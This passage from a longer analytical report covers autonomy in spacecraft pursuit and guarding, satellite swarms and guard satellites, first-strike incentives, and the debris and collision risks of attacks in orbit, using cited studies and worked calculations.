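The planners in the Stanford study calculate each maneuver from scratch. In reinforcement learning, a program instead practices in a simulator, receives rewards for good results and gradually adjusts a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into commands. Training takes a lot of computing, but the finished policy needs little, which suits a satellite with a weak processor. Eddy and colleagues did not test learned policies but propose adding them to the same comparison.

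Drones have already gone further. *AgilePE* (2026) describes two small quadcopters that learned pursuit and evasion by playing against each other in simulation. The policies then controlled separate drones without additional training, issuing commands 60 times a second.

Researchers have tried similar methods on satellites in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that trained a varied population of policies for one-on-one games in GEO, so that a policy would meet more than one style of opponent. However, the game assumed that both sides had the same data about their orbits. Lu and colleagues conclude that such policies have proved effective only against the kinds of opponents, and with the kinds of information, used in their tests. This is a serious limit for a weapon or a guard satellite, because an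 enemy would look for behavior that the training left out.

In a review of 203 papers on reinforcement learning for spacecraft, roughly nine in ten went no further than simulation. Three reported tests in orbit, but two of those described the same experiment, so the review includes only two distinct flight demonstrations.

In one test on May 27, 2025, the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory used a learned policy to steer Astrobee, a free-flying robot, inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer* that, as far as they know, nobody had done this in space before. They trained the policy in simulation on robots of varying mass so that it would cope with differences between the simulator and the real machine. The test was a modest success. Lu and colleagues note that the first attempt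 to return to the dock triggered a safety recovery and that an operator had to start the second, which worked. In another maneuver, the robot stopped short of the intended half meter but close enough to count as a success.

In *LeLaR*, Djebko (2025) reports the other demonstration, in which a learned controller turned a small satellite called InnoCube to point in chosen directions. According to Lu and colleagues, the learned controller pointed the satellite to within one degree on each axis in all seven of its trials, while the satellite's usual controller did so in three of seven. Pointing matters in a chase because a camera has to stay on its target, but InnoCube did not change its orbit and had no opponent.

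Machine learning may help less in orbit than it does with drones. Airflow is hard to model, but the motion of satellites near one another follows three short equations that a planner can use directly. Learned policies also come without guarantees about how they behave outside their training, so engineers often pair them with a monitor that checks each command and switches to a simpler backup controller if the command looks unsafe. This makes sense for docking, but in combat an opponent who learned what trips the monitor could maneuver to trigger the switch, leaving the satellite with the weaker controller.

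### What spacecraft have done in orbit

Spacecraft don't need a learned policy to approach one another without step-by-step commands. In 2005 NASA launched DART, which was to find a target satellite and maneuver around it with no help from the ground. Navigation errors made it use up its propellant early, and it bumped into the target. Two years later the two American spacecraft of Orbital Express docked, transferred fuel and swapped a battery, much of it under onboard control. SpaceX's Dragon capsules now routinely dock with the space station by themselves while people watch and can step in. In all these cases the target either did not maneuver or cooperated.

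The Victus Haze spacecraft come closest to being an exception. Jackal launched on May 3, 2026, and Puma on June 19, according to Breaking Defense's *Space tag* (2026). Jackal first found and photographed Puma, which was not trying to escape. *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission* (Dinner, 2026) describes this as the Space Force's first tactical intercept of a target in orbit. The companies then swapped roles, and Rocket Lab says its spacecraft tracked, approached and photographed the target in under 59 hours, 25 hours ahead of the deadline. The July 14 pursuit followed. The Space Force sets the objectives and boundaries, but neither company knows exactly what the other's spacecraft will do.

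True Anomaly sells autonomous spacecraft and presents the pursuit as a case for them. But by its own description, people planned the burns and software sped up their work. On the scale of autonomy, the spacecraft was supervised at most, and its path was closer to that of a ground-commanded one.

Two spacecraft owned by the American company Impulse Space came much closer to each other than Jackal came to Puma, passing within 650 feet (200 meters) (Wall, 2026, *2 private spacecraft zoom within 650 feet of each other*). That is within the distances in the Stanford simulations, but one company owned both craft, so the pass was not a contest between opponents. U.S. Space Command held its first "Apollo Maneuvers" exercise, in which spacecraft maneuvered through simulated contested conditions (Tingley, 2026, *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space*).

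Victus Haze has several more rounds to come. Rogers, True Anomaly's chief executive, told Breaking Defense that the time limits would shrink and the target's behavior would change, and he promised "more autonomy" in comments to Payload. If Jackal and Puma repeat their chase at a few hundred meters, the crew will no longer have half an hour to plan, and the conditions will be much closer to those of the Stanford pursuit game. A real test of the guarding game would need a third spacecraft.

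## Autonomous targeting and satellite swarms

An attacker would probably send more than one spacecraft to disable a guarded satellite. A swarm is a group of spacecraft that coordinate their actions among themselves, whereas satellites in an ordinary constellation may each just follow orders from the ground. People worry most about swarms that pick their own targets and attack them without waiting for a person to approve. Satellites can already do parts of this, but news reports about "autonomous targeting" often treat these abilities as one.

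### Recognizing, choosing and attacking

Recognizing a target means finding an object in sensor data and working out what it is. Choosing a target means deciding which of the recognized objects to act on, and attacking it means getting into position and using a weapon. Some systems do only one of these, such as a camera satellite that flags ships, which only recognizes targets, or a missile whose crew picked its target before launch, which only attacks.

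Satellites have recognized features on the ground for two decades. From 2004, software on NASA's Earth Observing-1 could spot a volcanic eruption in an image and schedule a second look. In July 2025 NASA tested newer software on CogniSAT-6, a commercial satellite the size of a briefcase. The satellite tilted to look ahead, checked the image for clouds, and then photographed the ground below or skipped it, all within about 90 seconds. In May 2025 China launched 12 satellites for the Three-Body Computing Constellation. They carry AI processors and laser links to analyze data together in orbit. Aerospace Corp., a nonprofit that does research for the U.S. government, plans to launch two small satellites with graphics processors and close-inspection sensors in 2026 or 2027. Outside users will be able to try their own software on them.

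Analyzing images on board the satellite appeals to militaries because it is faster. A one-gigabyte image takes 80 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second, and the satellite may first have to wait for a ground station. A message giving a ship's type, position and time fits in a few hundred bytes, which almost any relay can carry.

Recognizing another spacecraft is harder than recognizing a ship. Programmers can train software on many thousands of pictures of ships, but they have few pictures of any particular foreign satellite, and glare and deep shadow change how it looks from minute to minute. Even a correct identification doesn't show what the satellite is for, because a repair craft and a weapon can look the same.

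Most public examples of satellites choosing their own targets involve photography. The South China Morning Post reported in 2023 that researchers at Wuhan University let software run a small satellite, Qimingxing-1, for 24 hours. The software turned the camera toward Patna, home of an Indian regiment that had fought Chinese troops in 2020, and toward Osaka, a Japanese port that American warships sometimes visit. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, a scheduler picked the next target in about 10 milliseconds. With many requests to choose from, it outperformed a conventional program that had an hour to plan, and collected about 80 percent of the maximum any schedule could collect. That share fell to 68 percent when the requests clustered around cities. Pointing a camera at the wrong city wastes a few minutes, so a success rate that is acceptable for photography could be far too low for a weapon.

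No government has publicly shown a satellite attacking on its own decision. Dinner (2026), in *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*, quotes an account of electromagnetic warfare in which a human operator "locked onto the target" and adjusted the weapon herself. Software is moving closer to controlling satellites, though. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reports that the two companies ran an AI pilot aboard a satellite in low orbit, but piloting does not involve choosing whom to attack. Bajraktari's *AI+ Space*, a summary of a December 2025 conference in Washington, recommends that AI help people with counterspace operations, among other jobs, because orbit is getting too busy for them to manage alone, but it does not describe an existing weapon.

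### What a group adds

A group can track a target better than one spacecraft can. A single camera measures the direction to an object but not the distance. Two cameras can triangulate, and if they are a distance b apart, the target is R away and each direction is off by an angle ε, the error in the distance is roughly:

error ≈ R²ε / b

With cameras 10 km apart, a target 100 km away and an angular error of one ten-thousandth of a radian, the estimated distance to the target is off by about 100 meters. Halving that distance cuts the error to a quarter. Better tracking could matter a good deal, because an average error of 3.5 meters was enough to ruin the planning pursuer's performance in the Stanford simulations.

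Attackers can also come from several sides. The best planning guard in those simulations used about 3.5 meters per second of delta-v on an interception. If a guard with the same engine has built up 3 meters per second chasing one attacker, it needs five minutes of full thrust to stop and drifts another 450 meters while braking. An attacker on the far side needs only about seven minutes to get from 1 km away to within 50 meters of the satellite, so a guard drawn to the wrong side may not get back in time.

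A group of satellites can also make a target use up its propellant. An evader with as much thrust and propellant as its pursuer can usually escape, but only by burning most of its propellant, which leaves it hardly able to maneuver when a second pursuer that has been coasting goes after it. In *Satellite Chasers*, Mehlman and Falco (2024) trained software to evade two pursuers at once, and varied the pursuers' tactics so that the evader wouldn't learn to beat only one style.

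Finally, a group of satellites can keep working after losing members. Lu and colleagues describe simulated satellites that reassign their work after a failure without retraining. Their review also covers swarm-against-swarm pursuit, but the software in one such study had been shown to work only when the ratio of the two teams' sizes was close to the ratio in training. An enemy that lost or added a few craft would move the ratio away from the one used in training. In a laboratory test of formation flying, eight vehicles floating on air followed paths computed beforehand, so the test did not run the learned coordination live.

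All of these advantages require some communication, and an enemy can attack the links. *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026), a survey of software for satellite groups, recommends that satellites fall back on conservative rules when messages arrive late or not at all. Sending a message can also reveal the sender. Eddy and colleagues' simulator can model this risk, but they used only one craft on each side, so they have no results on it.

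Collision avoidance offers some evidence on how much communication a group of satellites needs. *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints* (2026) compares three ways of planning in 52 simulated close passes. Satellites that planned together only when ground stations allowed it did nearly as well as a central planner, while synchronizing an average of 19.4 times instead of 27.2. Satellites that planned alone did worse, though none came within the 1 km danger limit. But all the simulated satellites were set to avoid collisions, and the gaps in contact followed a timetable. In a fight, the enemy would try to cut communications when the satellites most needed them.

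Laser links are much harder to jam than radio because the beam is so narrow, but the narrow beam also means each craft has to point very accurately at its partner, which is difficult for a small satellite during a hard maneuver. An attacking swarm can avoid some of this problem by following a stored timetable, which is enough to make five craft arrive together. The craft then need to communicate only if the defender does something the timetable didn't allow for.

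### Five attackers against five guards

In the Stanford simulations, a planning guard stopped an equally capable attacker 83 percent of the time. Suppose that five attackers approach one satellite and each meets its own guard. If q is the chance that a guard succeeds and n is the number of attackers, the chance that at least one attacker gets through is:

1 − qⁿ = 1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61 percent

Even with one guard for every attacker, the chance of losing the satellite rises with the number of attackers, because only one has to get through. If each guard wins 83 percent of its encounters, the chance of a breach is 17 percent with one attacker, 61 percent with five and 84 percent with ten. To keep it at 17 percent against five attackers, each guard would have to win 96 percent of the time.

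The defender can add guards, and it can use them more cleverly:

| Guards facing five attackers | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 5, one per attacker | 61% |
| 7, one per attacker plus two that go after any the others miss | 10% |
| 10, two per attacker from the start | 14% |
| 15, three per attacker from the start | 2% |

Seven guards that cooperate do better than ten that don't. Usually at most one of the first five guards misses, so both reserves can chase the attacker that was missed. The defense is sure to fail only if three or more miss, which happens about 4 percent of the time. The reserves need time to see a miss and react, which they have if the attackers arrive one after another. If all five arrive in the same minute, the reserves probably can't react in time, and the defender has to assign guards beforehand.

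This arithmetic assumes that the guards succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful if they all run the same software. In the extreme case, the software either forecasts this type of attacker correctly or it doesn't, so all five guards succeed or fail together. The chance of a breach is then only 17 percent, but extra guards with the same software don't reduce it, and when the defense fails, all five attackers get in. Mixing several kinds of guard software would protect against such a shared failure.

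There are no published figures for several guards against several attackers in orbit to test these claims, but there are some for drones. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, compares two sets of tactics in simulations of interceptor drones protecting fixed sites. One gave each interceptor a target and sent it straight there. The other treated the intruders as opponents trying to win and let interceptors swap targets during the fight. Against intruders that could dodge, the second set raised the chance of a successful defense from 94.6 to 96.8 percent. The gain was small, and the simulations favored the defenders, who were always faster than the intruders and knew where everyone was.

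Better tactics only partly offset the harm from uncertainty about the attackers. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026), defenders that kept switching to the most pressing threat caught 99.9 percent of attacking drones when conditions were predictable and 85.6 percent when they weren't. At the lower rate, again assuming independence, at least one of five attackers would get through 54 percent of the time. The forecasts also depend on how the modeler handles losses. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), which models up to 70 defenders against 50 attackers, warns that one simplified model gave misleading answers in an earlier test because it exploited a physically impossible effect.

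Satellites can't turn sharply like drones, so none of these percentages carries over directly. Most work on orbital cases has progressed as far as scenarios with three spacecraft. In the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' 2026 "Capture the Satellite" contest, an attacker had to get past a guard to reach a target. According to *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026), competitors weren't told how the guard's software worked, which is closer to what a real attacker would face than a guard whose software is published.

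Guarding several satellites can cost far more than attacking one. Suppose a country has four valuable satellites, and guards cost the same as attacking craft. An enemy with five attacking craft can send them all against any one of the four. To have two guards for each attacking craft wherever they strike, the country needs ten guards at each satellite, or 40 in all. It therefore spends eight times as much as the enemy and still faces a 14 percent chance of a breach. If attacking craft cost half as much as guards, it spends 16 times as much. With enough warning, the country can do better by moving guards to the threatened satellite. In GEO, moving a guard 10 degrees along the ring takes about eight days, so guards that far away can help only if the enemy's approach takes longer than that.

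A large constellation avoids most of this problem because it can lose a satellite and keep working. Its owner therefore cares about the share of attackers that get through, which stays at 17 percent however many there are. Five attackers could destroy at most five of Starlink's 11,000 satellites if each is used up in its attack. Swarms therefore mainly threaten satellites that an owner has only a few of.

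### Plans for defensive swarms

Several companies propose to sell guard satellites in large numbers. The most ambitious proposal comes from Shield Space, a British startup. *Drone warfare in space* (Piesing, 2026) describes a carrier about the size of a car that would release up to 100 spacecraft, each about the size of a microwave oven. The spacecraft would use lasers or microwaves to protect Western satellites, and would keep working if they lost contact with their controllers. Graeme Ritchie, the company's chief executive, puts the price of 100 at less than £100 million.

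The figure is a sales claim for something that doesn't exist yet. According to Tech.eu's *Shield Space completes £2M raise to strengthen space security efforts* (2026), the company raised £2 million in January 2026. That is a fiftieth of the price it quotes for the full swarm. Its first test in orbit, Project Broadsword, will use two spacecraft. One will try to approach the other from 100 km to within 100 meters while operators gradually hand control to software, ending at what the company calls "approximately" full autonomy. In April, Via Satellite (2026) gave the launch date as the second quarter of 2027, but by November it had slipped to the fourth quarter. Both spacecraft will launch on the same rocket, and the announced plan includes neither a swarm nor a weapon.

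The carrier is a separate project called Nexus, which Shield Space is developing with the Bulgarian satellite maker EnduroSat. *Demonstration of the inspection cubesat is the first step*, published by Ukraine's space center, gives two sizes, about 200 kg and 500 kg, and a first demonstration date of 2028. If each small craft weighs 12 kg, a reasonable guess for the smallest size planned, 100 of them weigh 1,200 kg, more than twice as much as the larger carrier. The full swarm would need several carriers, and it isn't clear whether the price includes them. Piesing also points out that each small craft has to hold engines, power, sensors, a computer, laser links and a weapon.

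Other companies start from larger spacecraft. Pultarova (2026), in *Astroscale proposes fleet of 'bodyguard' spacecraft to protect satellites from orbital attacks*, reports that Astroscale, a Japanese company that develops craft to clear debris and repair satellites, wants to use the same technology to build a fleet of spacecraft that protect satellites from attack. Gorman (2026), in *European Bodyguard Sats are Closer Thank You Think*, reports that PAVE Space plans a demonstration flight of IBEX, a highly maneuverable craft that could carry commercial or military equipment.

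Governments have said less about guards. *U.K. Launches Dedicated Squadron to Protect Space Assets* (Holmes, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Britain set up its first squadron dedicated to protecting its satellites. The United States hasn't said whether any of its weapons in orbit work as a group. The best public demonstration of a swarm is NASA's civilian Starling mission, launched in 2023, which showed that four small satellites could share information and divide up scientific observations with little help from the ground. Piesing finds no sign that any of the leading space powers has demonstrated swarm combat in orbit, though they would have good reasons to keep quiet about it.

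Guards can be small only if they stay close to what they guard. Brilliant Swarms, a design for shooting down missiles from orbit, shows why. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) analyzes a version with 2,000 satellites 300 km up, arranged in groups of five. Neighboring groups along the same orbit are 2,100 km apart, so only five or ten of the 2,000 interceptors might be close enough to a given missile. Those interceptors also have to travel a long way in a few minutes, which takes a lot of propellant, and interceptors in past proposals weighed 1,000 kg or more. A guard flying beside its satellite can do its job with a few meters per second of delta-v, but it can't protect a satellite in another orbital plane.

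### Swarms and the pressure to strike first

A long approach warns the target's owner, but an attacker can make the approach in peacetime and stay nearby until war begins, and no crew can remain on alert for months. The Russian satellites that spent months near ICEYE-X36 could have done this. Eddy and colleagues cite more than six occasions between January 2024 and March 2025 when Chinese or Russian satellites came close to other countries' satellites without warning or explanation.

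The final approach then takes only minutes, so an operator on the ground would have trouble confirming that the attack was real, let alone stopping it. Letting the guard satellite's software respond automatically would save time but risk a mistaken response.

Stationing a swarm near its targets raises the gain from striking first, because the swarm could hit many satellites at once while their owner still hoped it was only inspecting them. It also makes waiting worse for the swarm's owner, because its craft are in plain view and within reach of any guard. In the earlier invented example, the strike threshold was 50 percent. If both countries have swarms waiting beside each other's satellites, the result of striking first might rise from 60 to 75 and the result of being struck might fall from 20 to 10, which would lower the threshold to 28 percent.

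Guards have the opposite effect. Suppose five attackers target each of four missile-warning satellites, and each satellite has five guards. With the 83 percent guard, at least one attacker gets through to a given satellite 61 percent of the time, so all four satellites are lost only 13 percent of the time (0.61⁴, allowing for rounding). Without guards, the attacking side could expect to get all four. A government that needs to blind its enemy completely, and expects severe retaliation if it doesn't, would find a 13 percent chance of success much less tempting. If both sides had guards that good, the two values might be 50 and 45, and the threshold would rise to 91 percent.

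A guard satellite able to intercept an approaching spacecraft can also approach somebody else's. EnduroSat advertises Nexus craft for inspection, tracking and "other responsive proximity operations against objects of interest", a much broader role than protecting a satellite. Space-based missile interceptors raise a similar concern. Machi, in *Apex Unveils Plans To Demo Space-Based Interceptors In 2026*, describes an American company's plan to adapt an ordinary spacecraft to carry them, and an interceptor agile enough to hit a missile from orbit could presumably hit a satellite.

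Rivals have reacted badly to weapons that the United States calls defensive. After the American announcement in September, China warned against turning space into a "battlefield", as CBS News' *U.S. confirms for the first time that it has deployed weapons* reports. Russia called for complete demilitarization, according to Randolph in *It's official*. Both governments have tested anti-satellite weapons, so neither is a disinterested critic. But each new set of guard satellites also gives other countries another reason to arm. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Randolph that many countries now reason that their satellites are at risk and that they therefore need weapons that can threaten other countries' satellites.

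How alarming guards should be to a rival depends on their orbit. In low orbit, a small guard is stuck in the orbital plane of the satellite it protects, because a craft built to maneuver within a few kilometers of that satellite doesn't need to carry the propellant for a plane change. A rival can see which plane the guard is in and work out that most of its own satellites are out of reach, at least until slow drift aligns some of the planes months later. In GEO, every country's satellites share the same ring above the equator. A guard there could move 10 degrees along the ring and stop beside a foreign satellite with a total velocity change of about 7 meters per second, so it could be protecting one satellite one week and in position to attack another the next. The few satellites that most need guards are mostly in GEO, where guards would alarm a rival most.

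Carriers make this worse. Trackers can count satellites that are flying separately but can't see how many are still inside a carrier. A cautious rival would have to assume the carrier was full, and would learn the real number only when it opened.

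## Debris and the cost of attacking in orbit

A guard satellite that stopped an attacker by ramming it would scatter the wreckage of both craft close to the satellite it was protecting. Any weapon that breaks a satellite apart leaves pieces in orbit that can hit other satellites, including the attacker's own. Many analysts expect this to make governments reluctant to destroy satellites. Whether they are right depends on how long the debris stays in orbit and how often it hits something, both of which engineers can estimate.

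### From one hit to a shell of debris

Two objects that cross paths in low orbit typically meet at about 10 km/s. At that speed each kilogram carries 50 megajoules, as much energy as 12 kg of TNT. As a rule of thumb, a satellite shatters completely if the impact delivers more than about 40 joules per gram of its mass. A 0.8 kg object, the mass of a solid aluminum cube less than 7 cm across, can therefore destroy a one-tonne satellite.

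Debris too small to shatter a satellite can still disable it, and there are far more of these small pieces than large ones. The OECD's *Managing vulnerabilities, dependencies and sustainability risks of the space economy* cites European Space Agency (ESA) estimates of about 54,000 objects larger than 10 cm and 1.2 million between 1 and 10 cm. Trackers regularly follow only about 45,860 objects, so operators get no warning of most of the pieces that could disable a satellite.

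When a satellite breaks up, its fragments fly off at slightly different speeds and spread along the orbit. If one fragment gets a forward push of 100 meters per second and another gets the same push backward, the first falls behind, as any spacecraft pushed forward does, and the two separate by 3,500 km per revolution. They meet again on the far side of the Earth after 13 revolutions, in less than a day, and by then the cloud has become a ring.

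The ring takes much longer to widen into a shell around the whole planet. Orbital planes drift at a rate that depends on altitude, so the fragments' planes slowly separate. After a break-up 860 km above the Earth, the planes of those two fragments would drift apart by about a fifth of a degree a day and face opposite ways after two to three years.

Only air drag clears debris from low orbit without anyone's help, and the air thins out very quickly with height.

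| Altitude | Typical time for debris to fall out of orbit |
|---|---|
| 300 km | Weeks to months |
| 400 km | About a year |
| 500 km | A few years |
| 600 km | Ten years or more |
| 800 km | A century or more |
| 1,000 km | A thousand years or more |
| 35,786 km (GEO) | Never, for practical purposes |

These times are approximate because light, flat pieces come down sooner than dense ones, and an active Sun heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which increases drag.

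A hit can send debris to higher altitudes. A fragment's new orbit still passes through the point where the satellite broke up, but a forward push raises the opposite side. At 300 km, a push of 35 meters per second raises the far side of the orbit to about 420 km, where the International Space Station flies. The fragment still returns to 300 km on each orbit, and the thicker air there soon brings it down.

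### What four tests left behind

Four countries have destroyed their own satellites with missiles since 2007. The altitudes below come from Orbital Radar's *Anti-Satellite Weapons*.

| Test | Altitude | Tracked fragments | Still in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | About 860 km | More than 3,500 | Most |
| United States, February 2008 | About 250 km | About 175 | None |
| India, March 2019 | About 300 km | About 130 | None |
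| Russia, November 2021 | About 480 km | More than 1,800 | Some |

Initial debris counts tend to be too low. Two days after the Russian test, Panda (2021) cited U.S. Space Command's figure of more than 1,500 pieces. The higher number comes from Samson's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (2026).

The Chinese test left by far the most long-lived debris because of its high altitude. Two years later, a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, accidentally hit a working American one, Iridium 33. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025) reports that the test and the collision together more than doubled the number of cataloged objects below 1,000 km. Most fragments from Russia's test, by contrast, re-entered within several years.

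The Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris from anti-satellite tests by the four countries since the early Cold War. Of these, 2,773 remain in orbit, only about 6 percent of all tracked objects. Accidents have contributed far more. According to ESA (2026), break-ups in 2024 alone added over 3,000 cataloged fragments, mostly because of faults in propulsion systems. Past tests are a poor guide to a war because each one destroyed a single satellite. Ten hits like China's would add about 35,000 fragments, equal to three-quarters of the number of objects now tracked.

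Even short-lived debris can be a serious nuisance for particular satellites. In early 2022, fragments of the satellite Russia destroyed caused surges of close approaches to working satellites, with tens of thousands in some weeks, according to eoPortal's *Orbital Debris*. The fragments came from an orbit tilted about 83 degrees to the equator. Many imaging satellites fly at about 97 degrees, which is the same slope traveled in the opposite direction, so they met the fragments head-on whenever the two orbital planes lined up.

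### How often things collide

A satellite's chance of hitting something can be worked out as if the other objects were molecules in a gas. If the satellite has a cross-section A and moves at a relative speed v, it sweeps through a volume Av every second. With n objects in each unit of volume, the number of collisions per second is:

rate = n × A × v

With one object per 10 million cubic kilometers, a cross-section of 10 square meters (0.00001 km²) and a speed of 10 km/s, a satellite's collision rate is 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁵ × 10, or 10⁻¹¹ per second. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so each satellite would have about 0.0003 collisions a year. Ten thousand satellites that never maneuver would have about three collisions a year, or half that if they hit only one another, because each collision would involve two of them.

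Parts of low orbit are now more crowded than that. According to *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025), satellites alone averaged about two per 10 million cubic kilometers around 550 km in June 2025, and three at the peak. The paper also uses a much larger cross-section of 300 square meters, which counts any pass that brings the centers of two satellites within about 10 meters of each other. A recent Starlink satellite is 29 meters long with its solar panels out, so such a pass could be a collision or a near miss.

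With their numbers, a shell 30 km thick around that height holds about 3,600 satellites, and a possible collision would occur there every 11 days if nobody maneuvered. With a cross-section of 10 square meters, there would be about one a year. The true rate is probably between these, and any estimate of collision risk depends heavily on what counts as a hit.

### The Kessler syndrome

Fragments from one collision can cause others. The NASA scientist Donald Kessler argued in 1978 that collisions could create debris faster than atmospheric drag removes it, a self-sustaining process known as the Kessler syndrome.

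A simplified equation shows why it has a threshold. Let N be the number of objects in a shell, k the chance that any given pair collides in a year, F the number of dangerous fragments each collision creates, and T the average number of years an object stays up. There are about N²/2 pairs, so without new launches:

change in N per year = ½FkN² − N/T

Collisions grow with the square of N, while losses to drag grow only in proportion to N. The population therefore grows without limit once N exceeds 2/(FkT). This threshold is 20 times lower where debris stays up for a hundred years than where it stays up for five. Detailed models treat satellites and fragments of each size separately but share this basic structure.

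Thiele and colleagues cite simulations in which altitudes above 600 to 800 km are already past the threshold, and a newer assessment in which the main Starlink shell is too. ESA expects collisions to keep increasing the amount of debris in low orbit even if all launches stop, and warns of a possible cascade "over the next centuries".

A debris cascade takes decades to centuries to develop, much longer than people often assume, because each fragment has only a tiny chance of hitting something large in any one year. Satellites would keep working during that time, though more would be lost and they would have to dodge debris more often. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a disaster after which shipping continued.

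### If satellites could no longer steer

Constellations avoid collisions mostly by moving out of the way. SpaceX (2026) told American regulators that Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026, an average of one every 76 seconds. Software on the satellites starts a maneuver when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas most of the industry uses a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

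Because the rule is so cautious, the number of maneuvers is a poor measure of danger. If every risk had been exactly at the threshold, skipping all 207,152 maneuvers would have led to an expected 0.06 collisions. Some risks were surely higher, but most of the maneuvers were probably unnecessary.

Dodging also leaves some risk of collision. Each maneuver cuts the chance to about one in a million, according to Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics interviewed in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026). Starlink may reach its millionth maneuver by June 2027, when the remaining risks would add up to a 63 percent chance of at least one collision.

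Satellites also fire their thrusters to keep their assigned places within a constellation. Thiele and colleagues' CRASH Clock estimates how soon a collision would become likely if all maneuvering stopped. It fell from 164 days in January 2018, before the large constellations, to 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days on May 4, 2026. Counting only passes within about 5 meters instead of 10 raises the June 2025 figure to 23 days. Scaling the 2026 figure by the same proportion gives about 10 days.

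The clock gives an average waiting time τ, and the chance of at least one possible collision within a time t is 1 − exp(−t/τ). For the 2026 figures:

| Time without maneuvers | Counting passes within 10 m | Counting passes within 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 5% | 1% |
| 1 day | 33% | 9% |
| 3 days | 70% | 25% |
| 2 weeks | Over 99% | 74% |

The percentages for short outages may be too high because the calculation assumes that satellites are scattered at random. Operators arrange constellations so that their satellites miss one another, and that arrangement would take time to break down. However, Thiele and colleagues simulated the satellites' actual orbits and found close passes about as often as the random model predicted. In one run, a satellite and a piece of debris came within 30 meters of each other in the first three hours. The clock leaves out objects too small to track, as the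 Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page notes, so it is too optimistic.

An attack on a constellation's control links could therefore create debris without any weapon touching a satellite. Jamming is unlikely to do this, because it affects only the satellites within reach of the jammer. A Starlink satellite cut off from the ground could still dodge at first, because its avoidance software is on board, but its information about other objects would go stale. A hacker who disabled the software or the thrusters across the whole constellation would do much more harm. Nearly all the danger in the June 2025 calculation came from collisions involving Starlink, so a hacker would need to break into only one operator's network.

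Nobody has publicly reported such an attack, but past incidents show where collision avoidance is weak. In 2019 a bug in SpaceX's alert system hid a rising collision risk, and a European satellite had to move instead of SpaceX's. During a solar storm in May 2024, nearly half of all working satellites in low orbit maneuvered within three days, and the expanded atmosphere made their positions hard to predict. Collision avoidance also relies on operators telling each other where their satellites will be. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often don't, and that some of the forecasts it does receive describe physically impossible paths. Rivals would presumably share even less in a crisis.

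Hacking satellites might cause irreversible damage, although governments tend to regard it as a reversible attack. A state might shut down an enemy's constellation for three days, intending to let it recover, and cause a collision in the meantime.

### Whether debris deters attack

Gilbert and colleagues point out that debris from a strike endangers every spacecraft at that altitude, including the attacker's own, and limits what the attacker can do there later. China has already had to launch an uncrewed Shenzhou spacecraft in an emergency after debris damaged the window of a crewed one, according to the U.S. Space Force.

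A rough calculation shows the risk that debris might pose to an attacker's own satellites. If a country shot down 100 Starlink satellites about 550 km up, and each broke into 500 trackable fragments, which is a guess, the 50,000 fragments would outnumber all the objects tracked today. Spread through a shell 300 km thick, their density would be about 2.8 per 10 million cubic kilometers. A satellite in that shell with a cross-section of 10 square meters would have about a 0.09 percent chance a year of hitting one. If the cloud also contained 22 smaller pieces for every trackable one, as the current debris population does, the chance of a hit by something larger than 1 cm would be about 2 percent a year.

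An attacker with 1,000 satellites in that shell would lose about 20 in the first year, and fewer later as atmospheric drag removed the debris. The loss would matter, but a government could easily accept it to win a war. Starlink's 11,000 satellites would lose about 220, more than twice as many as the missiles destroyed. A country with only 30 satellites there would expect to lose less than one. Debris therefore deters a state roughly in proportion to how many satellites it has at the same height, and for a state with few, the debris may be one reason to attack.

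At 800 km, the same cloud would last for a century or more, and the attacker's losses would accumulate every year. In the GEO ring, which all countries share, the debris would never clear. Collisions there are slower, at up to about 0.8 km/s between orbits tilted 15 degrees apart, but still fast enough to wreck a satellite. Nobody has tested a destructive weapon in GEO.

States' behavior gives mixed evidence of how much they care about debris. India chose a low altitude for its 2019 test, and the satellite that the United States hit in 2008 was already about to fall out of orbit, so both governments evidently cared about debris or about being blamed for it. In 2021, Russia fired at a satellite only about 60 km above the space station, and the crew, including two Russians, had to shelter. These were tests, which a country can easily skip or move. Several governments have found it easy to renounce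 them, and the title of the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* gives one reason.

Since 2022 Russia has had the means and a wartime motive to destroy satellites that help Ukraine. Fear of debris may be part of the reason it hasn't fired on them, but so may fear of American retaliation, or the fact that a few missiles would barely affect Starlink. Nobody outside the Russian government can tell which of these reasons mattered.

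The risk of debris deters attacks least when a government most needs the deterrent. Debris does its damage over years, while a landing on Taiwan would succeed or fail within weeks. A leader who expects defeat to end his rule is unlikely to care much about collision rates years later.

A country also has less reason to hold back if it expects an enemy attack to leave debris. Suppose that in the earlier invented example, where the strike threshold was 50 percent, debris does 10 points of harm. If only the country's own strike would leave debris, its threshold rises to 63 percent. If the enemy's strike would leave just as much, the threshold rises only to 56 percent, because an enemy attack would then do those 10 points of harm even if the country held back.

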